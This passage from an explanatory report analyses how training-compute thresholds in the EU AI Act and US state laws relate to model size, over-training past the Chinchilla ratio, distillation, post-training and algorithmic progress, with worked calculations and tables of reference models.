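| C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| B (images) | 1 billion | not given | – | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| H | 1 billion | not given | – | 6.5 × 10²³ |
| D | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 11,700 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,200 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 4,800 | 1.8 × 10²³ |
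| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 3,800 | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 870 | 7.5 × 10²² |

The largest model took the least compute to train. Model A has more than six times as many parameters as Model C, but its developer trained it on only about a tenth as much text, so training took a little over half as many operations. Size and compute do not rise together among these small models, although they mostly did among the large dense models of 2020 and 2021.

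Models A and C also show that the guidelines and the recital can give different results. Model A has well over a billion parameters and was trained on eleven times as many tokens as GPT-3, so it seems to satisfy recital 98 easily, but at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP it falls below the Commission's threshold. Model C is above the threshold but has fewer than a billion parameters, so it does not fit the recital's description. The conversion therefore reverses the outcome for two of the Commission's eight examples. The exceptions could correct this, since a provider can show that a model is less general than its compute implies, and the Commission can argue the opposite. But using them requires someone to examine what the model can do, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

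Model G's developer had 61 billion tokens of text and trained the model on them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. The formula counts repeated tokens the same as new ones because the chips do the same work for both. But the hundredth pass over the same text is unlikely to teach a model as much as new text would, so Model G's compute probably overstates its capability compared with that of a model trained on 10 trillion different tokens.

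For Models B and H the Commission worked from chip hours and chip speed instead of tokens. Model H took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations per second. Assuming the chips ran at half their peak speed,

370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP,

which the Commission gives as 6.5 × 10²³.

That result looks too high. Model H has a billion parameters, so by the formula 6ND it would have had to train on about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model in the table. Its developer may have used that much text, but it seems more likely that the chips ran well below half speed or that the reported hours include work other than ordinary training. If Model H used 36 trillion tokens, like Models C and E, its compute would be 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the published figure. The Commission lets providers use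 either the hardware method or the formula, provided that in their best judgment the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Here the choice of method could change the estimate by a factor of three or more.

The guidelines also limit the formula to "large" dense models, to ensure that attention operations are negligible. Their test is that the number of parameters must be much greater than one twelfth of the number of input tokens. This is very easy to pass, since the threshold for an input of 128,000 tokens is only about 11,000 parameters. Yet even in a large model, attention can require more operations than the rest of the model at about half that input length. A developer who trained a small model on very long passages could therefore pass the test and still considerably underestimate its compute.

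### What a billion parameters at 10²³ FLOP implies

By the Chinchilla rule, a model with a billion parameters should train on 20 billion tokens, which takes

6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

A single A100 chip working at its full rated speed could do that in less than five days. The Commission's figure is about 830 times higher. Solving the formula for the number of tokens gives

D = 10²³ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³,

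or nearly 17 trillion tokens, which is about 17,000 tokens per parameter. The consultation figure of 10²² implied about 1,700. Neither number comes from a scaling law. Both describe what developers do, since they now train small models far beyond the compute-optimal ratio to get better performance from a model that is cheap to run.

The conversion works well for the models it was based on, but the threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed number of parameters. The table below shows how many parameters a model needs to reach each figure at different numbers of tokens per parameter.

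| Tokens per parameter | Size at 10²² FLOP | Size at 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 9.1 billion | 29 billion |
| 870 (Model A) | 1.4 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 4,800 (Model F) | 590 million | 1.9 billion |
| 17,000 (the Commission's implied ratio) | 310 million | 990 million |
| 60,000 (Model C) | 170 million | 530 million |

A developer who followed the Chinchilla rule could train a 20-billion-parameter model, twenty times the size named in the recital, without reaching the 10²³ FLOP threshold. The model would train on 400 billion tokens, more than GPT-3 did, and the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a clearly lower loss for it than for a one-billion-parameter model trained with 10²³ FLOP, about 2.06 against 2.21. Few developers would now choose such a short training run for a model they mean to sell, so the gap may rarely matter. But at this scale the Commission's figure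 reflects commercial practice in 2025 more than it measures generality, and it will no longer correspond to the recital's one billion parameters if that practice changes.

A threshold at the Chinchilla figure of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP would have been worse, because it would have covered models that a student could train on a few rented chips without identifying general models any better. Keeping the recital's billion parameters would have covered Model A, missed Model C, and left "a large amount of data" undefined. Separate thresholds for parameters and tokens would have followed the recital most faithfully. With limits of a billion parameters and, say, 3 trillion tokens, Models A, D, E, F and G would count as general, but Model C would not. The Commission preferred a single number because it was simpler.

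### The EU thresholds at the end of 2026

Article 51(3) of the Act requires the Commission to amend the upper threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. Recital 111, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons why it might be. These can justify changes in opposite directions. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, as Anderljung and colleagues had suggested, if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading models. The Act is closer to the second approach, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those of the most advanced models.

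Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by spring 2026 experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 2023 compute threshold, which tens of models were likely to exceed within months. The Commission had not committed to an update.

EU legislators amended the Act that summer through the Digital Omnibus on AI but left the threshold unchanged. In the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56. The legal definition of a general-purpose model also stayed the same. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the changes to the Act's definitions concern only safety components and company sizes. The amendments took effect on 27 July, and on 2 August the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose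 models.

At the start of December 2026 the upper threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP, with no sign of a delegated act to change it. The Commission was focused on enforcement. Uuk (2026) reported in late November, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. He also described an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers calling for full enforcement of the rules. The signatories objected that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they wanted the EU to be able to check such claims, including those about compute.

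## Why are small models now trained far past the Chinchilla ratio, and what does that do to each measure?

The Commission's reference models have 870 to 60,000 training tokens per parameter, far more than the Chinchilla rule's recommendation of about 20. The rule minimizes loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a company that offers a model to the public also pays to run it every time someone uses it. That cost rises with the number of parameters but not with the amount of training text. A smaller model trained for longer can therefore be cheaper overall, even though it takes more training compute to reach the same loss.

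### The cost of running a model

Inference, which means running a trained model, uses only the forward pass. For a model with N parameters, that takes about 2N operations per token, a third of what training takes. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it did in training, it has used as much compute for inference as for training. For Chinchilla, that would be 4.2 trillion tokens, which a service handling 10 billion tokens a day would reach in about 14 months.

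Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how a developer should allow for this. Two of them, Nikhil Sardana and Jonathan Frankle, had presented a first version in 2023. Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss and looked for the lowest total compute:

C_total = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf,

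where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will read and write for its users over its lifetime. The developer has to estimate D_inf before training.

There is no general algebraic solution for the best size and token count, so they found them numerically. The condition that the best model satisfies is still simple. It is the Chinchilla condition with one extra factor:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β × (1 + D_inf/3D).

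The factor in brackets is 1 without inference and 2 if inference takes as much compute as training. In the second case, a 1% increase in parameters has to lower the loss twice as much as a 1% increase in training text to be worthwhile, because extra parameters add compute to both training and inference, while extra text adds it only to training. With the corrected constants, the best number of tokens for a model of a given size then rises by a factor of 6.7, to roughly 130 per parameter.

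The effect is small when inference demand is low. If a developer wants the quality of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects 100 billion tokens of inference, the best choice is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 1.18 times as much text. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects 10 trillion tokens of inference, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which cuts total compute by 28%.

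Counting operations understates the savings in money. Chips run efficiently while a model trains or reads a question, but they are mostly idle while it answers, because it writes one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips run at 50% of their peak speed for training and reading but at 1% for writing, and that an average request has 70 tokens of question and 215 of answer. At the chip prices they used, answering one such request costs as much as training the same model on more than a thousand tokens.

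On these assumptions, a developer who expects 1.5 billion requests and wants the quality of the 30-billion-parameter model should train 16 billion parameters on 3.35 trillion tokens, which saves 17%. With 17.5 billion requests, the cheapest choice is 8.6 billion parameters and 12.1 trillion tokens, about 1,400 tokens per parameter, which cuts the total cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. Sardana and colleagues concluded that anyone expecting about a billion requests or more should train smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

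They used the constants published in 2022, which contain a fitting error, so their 30-billion-parameter "Chinchilla" model trains on 52 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Correcting the constants strengthens their conclusion. In place of a 30-billion-parameter model trained at the usual ratio of 20 and used for 10 trillion tokens of inference, the corrected formula recommends a model with about 12 billion parameters trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 200 per parameter. This saves about 40% of the total compute for training and inference.

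### Does the loss keep falling?

This advice works only if small models keep learning from text far beyond the usual ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained almost entirely at ratios below about 100 tokens per parameter, so Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They didn't repeat any text. The loss was still falling at the longest run for each size, and average scores on a broad set of tests kept improving too. The evidence is thinnest for larger models, because only the 150-million-parameter model was trained beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter, and the 6-billion-parameter model was trained only at 20.

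The models also improved more slowly than scaling laws predict. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much additional text would help in the longer runs. Including the longer runs in the fit made the curve flatter, but no version closely matched the smallest model's long runs.

They also tested a claim by the researcher Harm de Vries that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size can't match the compute-optimal model, however much text it trains on. They saw no plateau in the loss, so they found no evidence for such a critical size. But a loss can keep falling without ever reaching the compute-optimal model's, because the Chinchilla formula gives each model size a minimum loss. With the corrected constants, that minimum implies a critical size of about 15%.

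### From LLaMA to Llama 3

Meta had adopted this approach before Sardana and colleagues worked out the theory. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, argued that the best model for a given level of performance is the fastest to run, not the fastest to train. They trained four models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters on 1 trillion or 1.4 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla amount.

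The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperformed GPT-3, which is 13 times its size, on most tests, including five of the seven common-sense tests with scores for both. It scored 78.1% to GPT-3's 60.5% on BoolQ and 73.0% to 70.2% on Winogrande, but trailed on PIQA, 80.1% to 81.0%. It could also run on a single graphics chip.

Longer training explains only part of this result. LLaMA 13B took about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute, and the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a slightly higher loss for it, 2.05 against 2.01. The extra text made up for much of the difference in size. The rest of the result is probably because Touvron and colleagues filtered their web text for quality and used several improvements to the standard model design that other researchers had proposed.

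Meta went much further with Llama 3, announcing the first two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in April 2024 (Meta, 2024). It estimated the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for the smaller model at about 200 billion tokens, but trained it on up to 15 trillion and found that it was still improving. Meta said that a larger model could match its performance with less training compute, but that developers generally prefer smaller models because they are more efficient to run.

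*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta gave the largest model in the family 405 billion parameters because its own scaling laws suggested that this size was about compute-optimal for its training budget. Meta deliberately trained the smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal.

The table lists these and other openly released dense models. The figures for Alibaba's Qwen2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 come from an Epoch AI database, and those for Microsoft's Phi-3 come from the online *synthetic pretraining tracker*. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them.

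| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 149 | 4.0 × 10²² |
| LLaMA 13B (2023) | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10²² |
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 1.8 trillion | 257 | 7.6 × 10²² |
| Phi-3-medium (2024) | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 343 | 4.0 × 10²³ |
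| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2-72B (2024) | 73 billion | 7 trillion | 96 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 26 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The largest models stay fairly close to the Chinchilla ratio and the smallest go furthest past it, partly because developers tend to train a whole family of models on the same text, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 405B trained on almost the same number of tokens, so the smaller one got about 50 times as many tokens per parameter.

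The Commission's examples show that by 2025 developers had gone further. The motive hasn't weakened. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

Mixture-of-experts designs also reduce the compute needed to run a model, but they make the ratio ambiguous. DBRX, a 2024 model from the software company Databricks, has 132 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active for any given token, and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. That is 91 tokens per parameter by the total count and 333 by the active count.

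### An 8-billion-parameter model against one four times its size

The corrected formula from Besiroglu and colleagues gives an estimate of the benefit and the extra compute that came from training Llama 3 8B for so long. The table compares Llama 3 8B with three hypothetical models that follow the Chinchilla ratio of 20, one with the same size, one with the same predicted loss, and one with the same training compute.

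| Model | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (15 trillion tokens) | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.02 | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 0.173 | 0.166 | 2.16 | 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 33 billion parameters, 660 billion tokens | 0.106 | 0.099 | 2.02 | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 77 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.079 | 0.072 | 1.97 | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |

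The extra text removes most of the text penalty and lowers the predicted loss from 2.16 to 2.02, the same as for a compute-optimal model with 33 billion parameters. That larger model would have taken 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Meta used about 5.5 times as much training compute to get a model with a quarter as many parameters.

The smaller model saves 50 billion operations per token, so after about 12 trillion tokens of inference it has saved as much compute as its extra training used. At the prices and chip speeds Sardana and colleagues assumed, the savings cover the extra training cost after roughly 3 billion requests. A widely used model can pass that point. Many people also run Llama models on their own computers, where memory may be a stricter limit than cost.

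These predictions extrapolate beyond the fitted data. Llama 3 8B is within the fitted range for size, but it trained on 30 times as many tokens as the longest run used to fit the formula. The evidence from longer runs is mixed. If the formula overestimates the value of text at extreme ratios, as Sardana and colleagues found for fits to short runs, Llama 3 8B would match a model with fewer than 33 billion parameters, and Meta used more than 5.5 times the compute needed to reach that performance.

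Meta's experience suggests the opposite. It reported that its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models improved "log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens, meaning that each doubling of the training data improved performance by roughly the same amount. The formula predicts that the doubling from 7.5 trillion to 15 trillion tokens lowers the loss by only a quarter as much as the doubling from 160 billion to 320 billion. If Meta's description also holds for the loss, the formula underestimates Llama 3 8B, and the penalty was smaller than 5.5.

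The formula also shows how much more text and compute a smaller model needs to reach the same loss as any compute-optimal model. The table lists these multiples, which are the same at every scale.

| Size, compared with the compute-optimal model | Training text | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One half | × 2.5 | × 1.3 |
| One third | × 6.3 | × 2.1 |
| One quarter | × 18 | × 4.5 |
| One fifth | × 70 | × 14 |

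Training a model at half its compute-optimal size takes only about a quarter more compute to reach the same performance, which is worthwhile for a company with many users. Below a quarter of the compute-optimal size, the compute needed rises steeply as the model approaches the smallest size that can reach that performance. Llama 3 8B, at slightly less than a quarter, is near the point where shrinking it further would take far more compute.

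### Harder to fine-tune

Longer training may also make a model harder to fine-tune, that is, to train further on a smaller, specialized set of examples, and the loss doesn't measure this effect. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters whose developers had published copies saved at different points in its training. They fine-tuned several of these copies in the same way and compared the results.

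Before fine-tuning, the copies trained on more tokens always did better. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of school science questions. Its overall performance fell to that of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens.

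Springer and colleagues attribute this to growing sensitivity. In models with 15 million to 90 million parameters, they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters and found that it did more damage the longer the model had trained. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. At first, the gains from more training outweigh the damage, but eventually the damage grows faster. Fine-tuning with smaller steps limits the damage, but the model may then learn the new task less well. The OLMo copies came from a single run with a changing learning rate, which could have affected the comparison. The small experiments rule this out as the explanation because each model had a complete schedule of its own.

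It is unclear how far the finding applies to commercial models. Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but those models had only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the decline in OLMo-1B began at roughly 2,500. If the ratio is what matters, the larger models had not been trained for long enough to show the decline. Llama 3 8B's ratio is between the two. The Commission's smallest reference models have ratios far above both, and their developers still released them, which suggests that any damage was tolerable or that the developers found ways to limit it.

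### Errors in opposite directions

Over-training makes parameter count understate a model's performance and training compute overstate it. At the Chinchilla ratio, a model the size of Llama 3 8B would take 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, while a model trained with as much compute as Llama 3 8B would have 77 billion parameters. The formula predicts the same loss for Llama 3 8B as for a compute-optimal model trained with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Measured in compute, parameter count therefore understates its performance by a factor of 17, and training compute overstates it by a factor of 5.5.

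A rule meant to pick out capable models for a closer look can miss an over-trained model if it uses parameter count. Llama 3 8B, for example, was too small for the US government's 2024 study of openly published models. A rule that uses training compute is more likely to cover an over-trained model than a compute-optimal one of the same quality, so some developers have to comply with rules meant for better models.

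Over-training alone therefore doesn't let a developer stay under a compute threshold. Suppose a developer wants to match a compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the multiples in the table above, a model half the size needs 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a model a third of the size needs 2.1 × 10²⁵. The smaller model could evade a limit on parameters, but it would go further over the limit on compute. This holds whatever the exact constants are, because the compute-optimal ratio is by definition the one that reaches a given loss with the least compute, as long as the text and methods stay the same.

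Training compute could greatly overstate a small model's capabilities. A model with 8 billion parameters would have to train on about 208 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. By the formula, even unlimited text would only make it as good as a compute-optimal model with about 55 billion parameters, which takes 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The AI Act would presume that the 8-billion-parameter model had high-impact capabilities, although a model trained with a thirtieth of the compute could match it.

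Training compute may overstate the risk of these models less than it overstates their capability, because capability isn't the only source of risk. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about a quarter of the memory of one with 33 billion and a quarter of the arithmetic per token. More people can run it on their own machines, and someone with a fixed number of chips can run about four times as many copies. This is a reason for regulators to track parameter count as well, as a sign of how easily a model can spread rather than how capable it is.

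Within one family of models, parameter count can still rank capability. The fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters scored 69.4%, 83.6% and 87.3% on MMLU. Ranking them by training compute gives the same order because they all trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Ranking by parameter count fails between families. Chinchilla has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but scored lower, at 67.6%, and the two models took similar amounts of compute to train.

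Over-training can't explain why the smaller model did better, since the formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla, 1.97 against 2.02. Some of the difference may come from fine-tuning, which Chinchilla did not have, or from test questions that were in the newer model's training text. But Meta credits most of the progress in its Llama models to better and more varied data along with larger training runs. Better data improves a model without adding operations, so it can lower the compute needed for a given capability, which over-training cannot do.

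## Can a small model be highly capable and stay under a compute threshold?

Over-training improves a small model by using more operations to train it, which moves it closer to a compute threshold. To build a strong model with fewer operations, a developer has to get more capability out of each one. Developers can do this with better training text, training on a stronger model's outputs, further training on problems with checkable answers, and longer reasoning when someone uses the model.

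DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, combined several of these methods. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a later version of R1, built on the same base model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train (the main training run on general text). That is about a third of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and 100 to 200 times less than the post's figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released a month after R1. The table shows the scores the two companies reported.

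| Test | R1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 71.5% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2024 (a high-school mathematics contest) | 79.8% | 36.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 62.5% |

R1 matched GPT-4.5 in science and easily beat it in mathematics, but it answered far fewer factual questions correctly. R1 is small only in compute. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

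### Better text and synthetic text

Much of the text on the web is repetitive or badly written, and a model learns little from it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that removing duplicates and weak passages can reduce the number of training tokens without hurting performance. Training compute then falls in proportion. Developers can also add synthetic data, which is text written by another model, such as textbook-style explanations and worked exercises.

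Microsoft's Phi models rely on both methods. Phi-4 (Abdin, Aneja et al., *Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024) has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Its predecessor, Phi-3-medium, was the same size, trained on about half as much text, and scored 31.2% on GPQA. Phi-4 scored 56.1%, ahead of the 50.6% scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had generated some of Phi-4's training data.

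By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the extra text lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.01, so most of the gain must have come from what the text contained and from better training after the main run. Some test questions may have leaked into the training data, but Phi-4 also beat GPT-4o on mathematics contests held in November 2024, after Microsoft collected its data.

Phi-4's factual knowledge did not improve. It answered 3.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 7.6% for Phi-3-medium and 39.4% for GPT-4o. But Hooker notes that retrieval can supply missing knowledge by letting a model look up documents as it answers, with little or no training compute. She thinks this could add to the risks in biology and cybersecurity, where misuse depends on current information.

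### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The student learns more from each token than it would from ordinary text, because the teacher can write out its reasoning or give the probability of every possible next token, while ordinary text shows only the token that came next.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on a Google model's reasoning for 1,000 questions. This took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Alibaba model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 27% to 50% (from 8 to 15 of the 30 questions). Alibaba used up to 18 trillion tokens to pre-train this family of models, so pre-training the original model took roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 140,000 times as much as the fine-tuning.

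Alibaba's model had evidently learned most of its mathematics before fine-tuning, since a thousand examples can't teach a model mathematics. The examples taught it to reason at length before answering, which added very little to its total training compute. *s1* is an extreme case, but fine-tuning generally takes little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts it at typically less than 1% of pre-training compute.

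### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how new reasoning methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. Until about September 2024, developers usually used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the training that follows it. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer with a budget of $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million and leave post-training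 unchanged. The factor of ten is a rough estimate from limited data, and it depends on the test used to measure performance.

Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although the exact figures are uncertain. Each earlier generation had taken about 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI got better returns from post-training a smaller model, and didn't have the time, chips or data to do the same post-training at GPT-4.5's scale. The comparison covers only the final training runs, and GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

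According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so these models probably used less than 6 × 10²⁵. That puts them above the EU threshold but below the 10²⁶ in the California and New York laws. A model could therefore be among the best in the world in 2025 and stay under the state thresholds without its developer trying to avoid them.

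Epoch AI did not expect this to last. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. Developers could not keep up that pace for much more than a year, because post-training would soon take up much of the total budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

### Reasoning for longer

A model can also use more compute each time it answers, by writing a long chain of reasoning or by producing many answers and picking the best. These operations happen after training, so training compute thresholds don't include them. Muennighoff and colleagues made their model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 50% to 57% without further training. That is only two more questions out of 30, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

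*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a large increase in inference compute could make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it, which would undermine the use of compute thresholds. It adds that gains tend to level off until researchers find ways to use the additional compute, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much might waste most of it.

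Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that post-training enhancements, such as fine-tuning and prompting methods, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like an unenhanced model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Hooker cites the same research but describes the gain as 5 to 20 times in performance, which would be much larger, because by the corrected Chinchilla formula 20 times the compute lowers the avoidable loss by only about 41%.

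### How fast does the required compute fall?

Better model designs and training methods also lower the loss for a given number of operations. Researchers measure this by comparing the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in different years. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold reduction per year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated a halving time of about 8 months for language models between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. Their 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction per year.

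If the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes ln 10 / ln g years. A capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP would then need 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years if g is 3, or about 1.3 years if g is 6. The last column below applies each rate to the 38 months from October 2023, when the US order set its threshold, to December 2026.

| Fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute now needed for what took 10²⁶ FLOP |
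|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 4.3 years | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.4 × 10²³ |

At the middle rate, a model that matched the capability the US order had in view would now also fall below the EU threshold.

Progress on a dangerous skill could be faster or slower than these rates, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. They also left out post-training and longer reasoning, which can raise capability without lowering the loss, so a total of 6 times a year is plausible even though it lies outside their interval. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* suggests that the combined effect is fast, since capabilities that appear in the leading models are likely to become widely available within a year through open models that run on a personal computer. But this finding is about the computer needed to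 run a model, and the developer may have used a lot of compute to over-train it.

Heim and Koessler point out that lowering the threshold at the rate of algorithmic progress would hold the level of capability steady but bring in more and more small companies and academic groups. They treat that rate as the fastest a threshold might need to fall, because society may learn to cope with a given capability. Regulators could then lower the threshold more slowly or even raise it.

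### What the European Commission counts

Regulators can also count more of the work that goes into a model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines define training compute in two ways. For the 10²³ threshold, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, providers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, they count cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

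Cumulative compute includes the forward passes that generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. Providers have to count discarded samples too. If a teacher writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Providers can leave out:

- the generation of public synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell it from other public data
- tests and safety evaluations
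- failed experiments, and research that helps only because people learn from it
- the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning
- the training of a parent model used in distillation

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters wrote 1 trillion of those tokens, and the developer threw away nine of every ten that it wrote. The teacher's 10 trillion tokens took

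2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which brings the total to 2.6 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the threshold. If the developer publishes all the synthetic data, the count goes back to 6 × 10²³. The teacher's own training might have taken 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but none of that counts in either case.

Epoch AI also asked in 2025 whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that writes its data. The Commission's answer is defensible, because otherwise any model trained on the output of a model above the threshold would exceed it too, however weak it was. But the answer lets developers lawfully use distillation to transfer capability from a model above the threshold to one below it.

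If the student starts from the teacher's parameters, the teacher's training compute does count, as it does whenever a developer continues training an existing model or merges several. Pruning a 300-billion-parameter model and training the remainder further would therefore keep the original run in the total. A developer could leave that run out by training a model of the pruned model's size from scratch on the larger model's answers.

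### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the RAISE Act. The act still contained its clause on distilled models, with a minimum compute cost of $5 million, when the governor signed it in December 2025 (A&O Shearman, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*, 2026). At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, $5 million buys roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The clause would have covered a large commercial student model, but nothing as small as the *s1* fine-tuning.

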